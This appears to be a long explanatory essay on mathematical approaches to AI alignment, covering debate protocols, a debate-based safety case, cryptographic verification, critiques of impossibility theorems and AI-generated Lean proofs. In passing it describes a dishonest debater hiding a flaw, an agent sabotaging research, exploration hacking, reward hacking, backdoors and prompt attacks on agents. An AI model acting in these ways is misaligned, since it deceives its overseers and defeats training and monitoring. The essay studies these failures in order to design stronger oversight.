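*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who rewards the winner. In one example, a system called Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and another called Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of objections and leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches. If there were two possible statements at each of 20 turns, there would be 2^20 possible debates, about a million, and the judge would read only one. That debate is good evidence about the rest only if both systems choose their best arguments.

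Counting primes shows how checking one branch can be enough. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20, but suppose Alice claims 82,026. Alice must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, which contain 43,390 and 38,635 primes. Her two counts must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 splits a single number is left. The judge checks 20 additions and tests one number for primality instead of about a million.

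The same halving works for any computation in PSPACE. A machine with S bits of memory has only about 2^S possible states, so if it ever finishes, it does so within about 2^S steps. Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point, Bob chooses the half with an error, and after about S rounds the judge checks a single step. In logical notation, Alice can win a debate on question q if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

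meaning that Alice has an opening x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, Alice has a further statement x₃, and so on, until the judge H accepts. With a polynomial-time judge and polynomially many turns, formulas of this kind express every problem in PSPACE.

This ideal version assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows how many primes each half really contains. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as something to test in each setting.

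### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that the claim failed in experiments in which people debated physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters could break a false statement into so many difficult pieces that their opponents could not find the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this "obfuscated arguments problem" with a number x that is the product of two large secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't. But Alice divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. One of these claims is false, and Bob cannot tell which without factoring x, which would take far too long by any published method. He has a one in ten chance of picking the right range in the first round and a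 one in a million chance of picking correctly six rounds in a row, so Alice nearly always wins even though both debaters know her answer is false.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making Alice record the result of every step in a computation of T steps, some of which require human judgement. Bob either accepts the record or names one step that does not follow from earlier ones, and the verifier checks only that step. Bob can find an error by repeating the computation, so refuting a false record takes about as much work as doing the task.

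Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater needs time proportional to at most T log T and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. A theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) implies that the verifier needs to read only 23 bits for a computation with 2^20 logic gates: 20 for the position of the gate that Bob disputes, and three for Alice's values of its output and two inputs.

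People don't always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper has a second version of the protocol. In it, Alice might claim that 75% of raters would find a serious flaw in a study of caffeine. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks many raters and compares the result with Alice's figure. The theorem assumes that the final answer is not too sensitive to these rating probabilities. If each one shifts by at most s, the probability of a final "yes" must shift by less than K × s. The number of ratings needed grows as K². It is constant for a given K, but it can still be large. For K = 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis could probably reduce this a great deal.

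The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately, and a person with enough time must be able to check the whole argument. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to explain why every part works.

### Prover–estimator debate

The 2025 protocol again lets Alice break a claim into parts without writing everything out, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Instead, he estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one subclaim to examine further and predicts whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The protocol compares that estimate with Bob's estimates for the next level of subclaims or, in the last round, with a human judgement. If Alice is right, she gains in proportion to the error and Bob loses the same amount.

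In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. This makes Alice's main claim certainly false. Whichever range Alice picks, Bob's estimate for it is probably off by only 0.1, and Alice does not know where the factor is either.

The theorem requires that some version of Alice can answer every subclaim correctly. It also requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest ρ. If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies support it, which gives ρ = 4. A ten-step proof that fails if any step fails has ρ = 10.

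Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice's strategy is the best available given that Bob will respond to it as well as possible, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε share of questions correctly. The proof requires each condition to hold on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and a target of 95% correct answers, that allows at most about 2.4 exceptions per million questions. If each claim also has ten subclaims, the proof's bound on Bob's size is about 4 × 10²² times the length of the question, ignoring constant factors, with each unit allowed to consult Alice. Real debaters may need far less, though the theorem does not show this.

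If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but Bob can still defeat false claims, so instability makes the protocol less useful but no less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the rest. A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

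### Experiments with judges

In a small 2018 test by Irving and colleagues, a classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels. Later experiments used written arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters quoted evidence from a text to human judges. The judges could question the debaters and gave their verdicts as probabilities.

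*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results up to 2024. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this had not carried over to settings where both had much the same information. This gap is serious because people who supervise a very capable system may have all the relevant documents, and be able to check that quotations are genuine, but still be unable to follow the reasoning.

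### What a safety case needs besides the theorem

Buhl and colleagues describe how a developer could use debate to argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its work. The agent runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a report, and then the developer resets the data centre. The argument needs a theorem about the debate game, but most of the difficulties are in other parts of the argument.

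Training has to reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes. Algorithms can find such equilibria efficiently in games small enough to write as a table, but this is weak evidence that gradient descent on a large network will find them. A model might also avoid trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for ruling this out, including the singular learning theory measurements described earlier, but nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

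Prover–estimator debate needs human judgement to be accurate enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but biases that the judges share do not. Judges who see only the last subclaim can also miss a change in what a word means. "Tested" might mean "run once" in one branch and "run on every kind of input" in another, and the debate has no step that compares the two.

The remaining errors must also be tolerable. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 1% are wrong, it makes about 100 errors, and Buhl and colleagues assume that these are the most harmful errors it could make. The developer continues debate training during deployment to keep the error rate from drifting. If the training signal is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most proportional to Lk√T, where L is the largest loss from one decision, k is the number of decisions between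 updates and T is the total number of decisions. With L = £10, k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, Lk√T is £1 million, or £1 per decision, but the bound doesn't help if a single decision could destroy the company.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying a system after its developers have built it. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

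### Cryptographic guarantees

Debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt these assumptions and return to a single prover. Earlier work had shown that a single prover cannot succeed for every computation that uses a black box, so they study computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 judgements and stays the same if up to 1% of them change. If the prover misreports more than 1%, checking 300 at random finds a false one with 95% probability. If it misreports 1% or less, the result is still right. The prover can show with an ordinary interactive proof that it combined the judgements correctly.

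The spot checks work only if the prover cannot change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. Some of Chen and colleagues' protocols are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Others are faster but rely on cryptography, so they are secure only against polynomial-time provers. One tool is a hash function, which turns a long record into a short fingerprint that the prover sends in advance. The hash function is collision-resistant if every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding two records with the same fingerprint. "Negligible" means that for every fixed c, the chance is below 1/nᶜ once the key length n is large enough.

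Cryptographers justify such claims by reduction: they show that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. For example, take a prime p and numbers g and y = gˣ mod p, where x is secret, and define

h(a, b) = gᵃyᵇ mod p.

With p = 23, g = 2 and y = 13, the inputs (3, 1) and (7, 2) both give 12. Let x be the discrete logarithm of y, so that 2ˣ leaves remainder 13. Then 2³ × 2ˣ and 2⁷ × 2²ˣ leave the same remainder. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so 3 + x and 7 + 2x are equal up to a multiple of 11. This gives x = −4, which is equivalent to 7, and 2⁷ = 128 does leave remainder 13. Any method of finding collisions therefore also finds x. For suitable primes hundreds of digits long, no published method finds x in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

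A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. To prove knowledge of a secret x, where y = gˣ is public, the prover picks a random k and sends t = gᵏ. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for k or k + x, then checks that gᵏ = t or that gᵏ⁺ˣ = ty. Anyone able to answer both questions could subtract the answers to get x, so a prover who doesn't know x fails at least half the time. The verifier learns nothing about x, because anyone could produce an identical-looking record without knowing x, by choosing the question and answer first and then calculating a t that fits. In principle, a developer could similarly prove, without revealing a network's weights, that the network passes an agreed test.

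Cryptographers can specify exactly what counts as a break, such as a forged signature, and can base security on problems that many experts have failed to solve. In a similar argument for alignment, any AI system that deceived its overseers would provide a method for solving one of these problems. Nobody has found such an argument for a large AI system.

### When hardness assumptions fail

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that for some c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest 3-SAT puzzles with n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof checked in Lean. The new algorithm runs in 2^(o(n)) time, which means the exponent grows more slowly than n.

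The algorithm does not threaten encryption. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it merely tries every possibility on puzzles with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger puzzle. The theoretical damage is greater, because every proof that assumes the hypothesis to show that a problem is hard has lost that premise.

Most cryptography assumes only that attacks take more than polynomial time, and the refutation doesn't contradict that. Factoring algorithms have been faster than exponential for decades, and engineers responded by using longer keys. But guarantees that assumed fully exponential hardness may no longer hold. Inverting a function computed by a circuit with O(n) gates amounts to solving a 3-SAT problem with O(n) variables, so it takes only 2^(o(n)) steps. The refutation doesn't affect the debate theorems, which don't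 assume that any problem is hard, or the NP-completeness of verifying neural networks.

P versus NP is still open. A practical algorithm showing that P = NP would break nearly all the cryptography in everyday use, but a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that this cryptography is secure, because factoring and discrete logarithms could still be easy.

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that the NSA did not name the affected systems but urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should also resist quantum computers. The next day NIST (2026),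 the US standards agency, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Even so, decades of failed attacks are now weaker evidence than they were, because most came before AI systems that can find new algorithms. If a guarantee is meant to contain such a system, the system may be the most capable attacker. This affects both the delivery drone that obeys only signed commands and Ammann's proposal to use cryptographic authentication to link a proof to a particular machine.

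Designers can reduce the risk by making algorithms replaceable and requiring two signatures based on different hard problems, although one advance in mathematics might break both.

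## Whether impossibility theorems rule guarantees out

Some researchers argue that no future mathematics can guarantee the safety of a very capable AI system, because existing theorems rule it out. Many of these arguments start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns properties of what a program computes (its output for each input), not of its code. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

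The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in every case. If one could, it could be used to write a program D that takes the code of any program p, determines whether p would stop when given its own code, and then does the opposite. When given its own code, D would stop if and only if it did not stop.

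Now suppose an algorithm could decide whether any program is safe. Suppose also that a program that never outputs anything counts as safe, and that some program G is unsafe. To find out whether program a stops on input i, write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs a on i and ignores the result.
2. It then behaves exactly like G.

If a stops, the new program is as unsafe as G. If a never stops, the new program never reaches the second step, so it is safe. The safety algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. If producing no output counts as unsafe, as it might for a heart pump, the same argument works with a safe program in place of G.

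### Designing a program so that a proof exists

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, and engineers can choose which program to write. For example, one loop might set n to 100, then repeatedly send a drone a command and subtract 1 from n until n reaches 0. It must end after 100 commands, as long as each command finishes. Another loop might search all the proofs of Peano arithmetic for a proof that 0 = 1, and stop if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this loop never ends, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A designer who needs a proof can use the first kind of loop. The seL4 microkernel shows that this approach can work for real software.

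A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". Many compilers, for example, reject every program whose data types they cannot verify, including some that would have run without error.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI, and the reply as well. It assumes a "judge" function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies the judge. But a developer can run the judge on each output and substitute a harmless default for any output it rejects. If the model and the judge always finish running, the combined system satisfies the judge whatever the model does.

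Agents are a harder case because they may call a network in a loop that never ends. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter that forces the loop to stop. They point out that this makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. Somebody also has to write the judge function, which raises the specification problem again.

Rice's theorem does not cover every property either. For example, whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input depends on how it runs, and anyone can check by running it for that many steps. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem cannot in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable.

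### Finite machines and self-modification

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds with Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can certify every safety rule that holds on finite machines of every size. But a developer needs the rule to hold only on the machines in use. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that verifying one fixed system at one moment is possible, though it may take too long.

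The paper also proves that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system that is currently safe, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The drone's height barrier is a counterexample, because it would still hold if the neural network rewrote itself every day, provided the network could not alter the backup controller. Gumbau Mezquita says such shields sacrifice generality. This one does, but only by stopping the drone from flying below 20 metres, as it was designed to do.

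Another argument in the paper is that only a general AI could supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. The argument applies to supervisors that must work out for themselves whether a system is safe, but not to a proof checker of a few hundred lines of code, which only has to check a proof that the system supplies.

Rice's theorem is more relevant when an attacker chooses the program. Nayebi proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever violate corrigibility. However, a randomised check can efficiently certify safety over a limited number of steps. An operator who suspects an attack can also reinstall a formally verified version.

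### Whether safe systems are too rare to find

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five separate arguments that alignment is impossible. It calls a policy perfectly safe if no input leads to harm, and robustly safe if, for every input, no other input within a small distance leads to catastrophe. Its first claim is that the set of weights that make a ReLU network robustly safe has measure zero, so randomly chosen weights are robustly safe with probability zero.

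The proof defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the network's weights. It also includes the claim that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can push any safe network's margin below the required level. This contradicts continuity, because a margin above the required level stays above it under every small enough change. Suppose a network computes ReLU(wx + b) for x between 0 and 1, and only outputs above 1 are harmful. With w = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the highest output is 0.5. Changing w and b by up to 0.2 each raises it to at most 0.9, so all of those settings are safe.

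Yao also sampled 50,000 random linear policies and found that 0.372% of them, about 186, had a hazard probability below 1%. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, and claims elsewhere that the measure is still zero when a small error is allowed. But random sampling would almost surely find no members of a set of measure zero. The proof that extends the theorem to small errors also reverses a set inclusion. Policies with an error of at most 0.1% are a subset of those with an error of at most 1%, so the rarity of policies in the smaller set is no evidence that those in the larger set are rare.

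Even if the safe set did have measure zero, training might still reach it. Yao rules this out by assuming that the safe set has very low dimension and that training paths avoid such sets, which amounts to assuming the conclusion. Gradient descent can converge to a set of measure zero. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂² has its only minimum at a single point. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies both weights by 0.8, so after 100 steps they are about five billion times smaller, wherever they started, which is close enough for any specification with a small tolerance.

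### Whether checking is too hard

The theorem on verification in *The Alignment Trap* is sound, but it supports less than the paper claims. Yao starts with a logical formula over yes-or-no variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is therefore perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for every input. Deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as the ReLU verification problem that Katz and colleagues studied.

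An unsafe policy of this kind fails on at least one of its 2^m inputs, so the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m. Since 2^−30 is less than one in a billion, the proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can test all 537 million of those. Yao states nearly the reverse, that this tolerance falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. For systems with longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate in the test conditions is below one in a billion.

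Yao replies that a low average failure rate is not enough, because a capable system will seek out the rare inputs on which safety fails. This justifies wanting a guarantee for the worst input, but the complexity theorem is about the worst policy, and developers can choose which policy to build, for example by training networks to be easy to verify. The theorem does not show that large language models must be among the hard cases. Hard cases do exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, which imply that someone can hide behaviour in a model so that no efficient method can detect it.

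### What counts as a catastrophe

A universal approximator is a type of network that can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) argues that any useful one must fail catastrophically almost everywhere, where a "catastrophe" is a large change in behaviour caused by a small change in the input. For ReLU networks, Yao counts every boundary at which a unit switches on or off as a catastrophe, but the output does not jump there; only its slope can change.

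The paper calculates that about 43% of the input space is catastrophically unstable for a network with 100 units and two inputs. Setting all the output weights to zero would make the network output 0 for every input, but the paper's formula would still give 43%.

The paper limits a safe network to a complexity of about 0.00003 units or parameters, so even one unit is too many. In the formula behind this limit, unstable points fill more of the space as the distance that counts as "near a boundary" shrinks, when they should fill less. With two inputs, one unit's boundary is a straight line. The strip within 0.001 of that line covers at most about 0.13% of a disc of radius 1, but the formula gives practically 100%.

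Yao's more general argument is that universal approximators can represent wildly unstable functions, and that useful ones must do so because real tasks require it. The first claim is true, but the same networks can also represent stable functions. For the second, Yao cites adversarial examples, such as images with tiny alterations that make a classifier mislabel them. These are a serious weakness of current networks, but people still recognise the altered images, so the correct answer is unchanged and the task does not require the instability. Yao also concedes that "a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe".

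### Unprovable truths about prompts

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) studies chatbots and AI agents whose operators want to block certain prompts. Vassilev calls a system secure if attackers cannot get forbidden prompts past its filters. The main theorem is that for any checker, there is a truth about forbidden prompts that the checker cannot verify. Vassilev concludes that any policy will let some harmful prompts through.

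The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. The unprovable truth is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. Anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text, so there are infinitely many of them. There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose the checker could verify, for some prompt x, that no program shorter than n bits outputs x. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified x, and output it. This program needs some fixed code plus about log₂ n bits to store n, or about 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. For large n, the program would be shorter than n bits, so its output of x would contradict what the checker verified.

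The argument shows that a checker cannot always establish how far a prompt can be compressed, but a filter does not need that information. For example, a policy of blocking every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, and a simple text search enforces it perfectly. The proof never shows that the unprovable statement leads to a forbidden prompt getting through.

A second version of the theorem covers prompts of limited length. But in one of the two cases in its proof, the statement about x is false for every forbidden prompt, so there is no true statement for the checker to miss. Because there are only finitely many prompts of limited length, a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter, although it would be far too long to write.

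Vassilev gives better evidence from practice. A user who writes "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be asking about history, asking about academic cryptography or seeking attack instructions. The paper also cites experiments in which prompt attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. A filter for harmful intent is hard to build largely because nobody has specified exactly what harmful intent is. Vassilev's advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the filters is sensible even without the theorem.

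### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, makes narrower claims. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method needs at least on the order of

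M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. With 10 objectives, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, this is about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, ignoring constant factors. The bound becomes prohibitive only if M or N is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective.

A stronger bound applies when N agents with M objectives first build shared starting beliefs about all D states, using messages in which each bit shifts the probabilities by a limited factor. They need on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart their beliefs start. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about 10¹⁵. With ν = 0.1, even two agents with one objective would need about 56 terabytes. Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement in this model, so agreement is possible but can require a lot of communication.

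The paper's claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" is stronger than its theorems support. One supporting result applies to only one family of sampling methods and to starting beliefs that differ by only about e^−D. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, such beliefs give nearly identical expected scores, unless the agents learn that they are in one of the rare states where they disagree. The result does support Nayebi's advice to concentrate checks on the most dangerous states.

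Designers can avoid the large overheads by using few objectives and a coarse description of the world. Nayebi recommends this and offers the five utilities for corrigibility as an example. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, since a system might know exactly what people want and not act on it. Nor does safety always require agreement, since the drone can obey its height limit without agreeing with anyone about values.

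### Testing an impossibility theorem

Another theorem in *The Alignment Trap* states that for every finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and still causes a catastrophe on an untested input. The policy can depend on the tests because they are chosen first. The theorem assumes that the system can distinguish the tested inputs from at least one other, which is realistic for a large model. Choosing secret tests at random after training partly avoids the problem, because a policy that fails often will probably get caught, though one that fails on a single rare input may not. A proof that covers every input in a region avoids the problem completely within that region. The theorem is therefore a good argument against relying on a fixed set of tests, but not against proofs.

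The same paper claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a policy that none of them can make safe. This is false, because a technique that replaces every policy with one that does nothing would make every policy safe. Since that technique would also make every policy useless, a correct version of the theorem would have to define usefulness and prove that no technique can make the policy safe while keeping it useful.

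## What changes when AI can write the proofs

Many open problems in alignment theory are exact mathematical questions, which AI systems have become very good at answering. In September 2026 OpenAI released solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that blow up in finite time. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the AI model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying for 167 years to prove this statement about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

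Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Confidence in the result therefore comes from computer checks. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day after its release. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems use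 only Lean's three standard axioms.

The checkers can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers (a public comparison now includes 36) and by building some that come with proofs of correctness. Two of the checkers with such proofs accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof is now very unlikely to pass all these checkers.

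### Formalising a theorem that learning theory needs

Resolution, a nonprofit that wants a priori confidence in advanced AI, has applied the same methods to alignment. It formalised the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 and that Watanabe's theory of learning relies on. By this theorem, a suitable change of coordinates turns a complicated function, near its zeros, into a simple product of powers times a factor that is never zero. The learning coefficient λ can then be calculated from the exponents.

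For the bowl K = a² + b², substitute b = ac in the region where b is no larger than a in absolute value. This gives

K = a²(1 + c²) and da db = |a| da dc.

The factor 1 + c² is never zero, so λ depends only on the powers of a. If K contains a^(2k) and the area element contains |a|^h, then λ = (h + 1)/(2k). Here h and k are both 1, so λ = 1, which equals d/2, the value for a regular model with d = 2 parameters. Real networks need long chains of such substitutions, and Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a suitable chain exists.

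*Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how Resolution did the work. A researcher and several AI agents first wrote two plans, a short one for people and a 112-page one that divided the published proof into very small steps. An orchestrator agent then assigned the steps to other agents, some of which worked out the mathematics informally while others wrote Lean or checked that the project was on track. The project took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of code, or roughly 23 cents a line.

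Mathematicians already accepted Hironaka's theorem, so the code is useful for what researchers can build on it. Resolution has already used the code to extend parts of singular learning theory, and hopes that a better understanding of sampling will help it shape how models learn. The main missing step is still a proof that gradient descent in large networks favours solutions with a small λ.

Formalisation can also be much cheaper. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026) writes that formalisation went from possible to easy in six months. He and his collaborators formalised a well-known theorem on fluid flow in about 48 hours (414,000 lines) and a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours. He recommends at least one $200 AI subscription, ideally two. His agents first map which statements depend on which others. They then write the most important ones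 in Lean and "freeze" them, so that no agent can later change a statement to make it easier to prove.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn against rushing. They argue that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it, and that poor code can be worse than none. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on sphere packing, the team already working on them found it easier to discard the AI's code than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues also expect little lasting value from the 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days to verify Fermat's Last Theorem. Resolution's code is a good start by their standard, though so far the evidence that it is useful comes from Resolution itself.

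### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem written as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would soon be noticed because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

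Suppose a developer wants a monitor that reads an AI agent's proposed actions and lets through at most one harmful action per million approvals. The developer asks an AI system to prove that there is a monitor m with

H(m) / A(m) ≤ 1/1,000,000,

where A(m) is the number of actions that m approves and H(m) is the number of those that are harmful. A monitor that approves nothing has H = A = 0. By convention, Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so this monitor satisfies the inequality and the proof takes a few lines. The code compiles, every checker accepts it, and a comparison tool confirms that it proves the requested statement. But the theorem says nothing about whether a useful monitor exists.

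The developer could add a condition that m approves at least 90% of the harmless actions. If 100 of a million proposed actions are harmful, m must now approve about 900,000 harmless ones and none of the 100, which is much harder. To find such gaps early, the developer could ask for a proof that a monitor rejecting everything does not qualify. No such proof exists for the original statement. Tests like this take little work, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody thinks of. For example, H might still count only the harms that appear in the developer's logs.

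People can read the Riemann hypothesis in Lean because Mathlib already contains the definitions it needs, but other statements are much longer. Xena reports that a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The classification of finite simple groups, which AI has also formalised, has about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the AI system proved the theorem, which mathematicians already believed. A new safety theorem has no such support, and if its proof turns out to be surprisingly easy, the definitions may be at fault.

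The theorem in a paper can also differ from the one in its accompanying code. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its recent theorems, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code stated the main result. Bhatt and Kollár (2026) are more careful in *Resolutions*, where they published 4.5 million lines of Lean that an anonymous person had sent them. The code extends the resolution of singularities to settings that Hironaka's theorem does not cover. A language model wrote explanations of some of the results, and Bhatt and Kollár say explicitly that they do not guarantee these explanations match the code.

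*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result applies to methods that must work in every case, and experts can still check one short statement. The mismatch does not make the Lean theorem false, and a developer who needs only the theorem can rely on the formal proof, provided the theorem is stated correctly.

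A readable proof is still useful when an assumption fails. The drone's barrier proof was simple enough that anyone could use it to work out what would happen in a gust stronger than the assumed maximum. If the proof had been unreadable, the drone's operator would have learned only that the guarantee no longer applied.

### From proving to defining

If AI speeds up proofs but not definitions, researchers will spend more of their time on definitions. How much faster they work overall depends on how much of their time now goes to proofs. A group that spends 60% of its time on proofs would work 2.5 times as fast if proofs took no time, while a group that spends 20% would work only 1.25 times as fast. Much of alignment theory probably resembles the second group, since researchers still disagree about how to define its central terms.

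People could write the definitions and theorem statements and leave the proofs to AI. One proposed project would do this for existing alignment research, possibly including logical induction, and publish the results in Lean. This approach works best when statements are short compared with their proofs, because people then have little to check.

When proofs take little effort, researchers can also improve their definitions. A researcher who proposes a new definition of harm could ask an AI system the same day whether the definition has the expected consequences and whether some absurd system satisfies it. Because Lean rejects any step that does not follow, formalisation would probably also have exposed several errors in alignment papers before publication, such as the faulty definition of stability in the first version of prover–estimator debate, or Yao's claim that safe settings of a ReLU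 network have measure zero.

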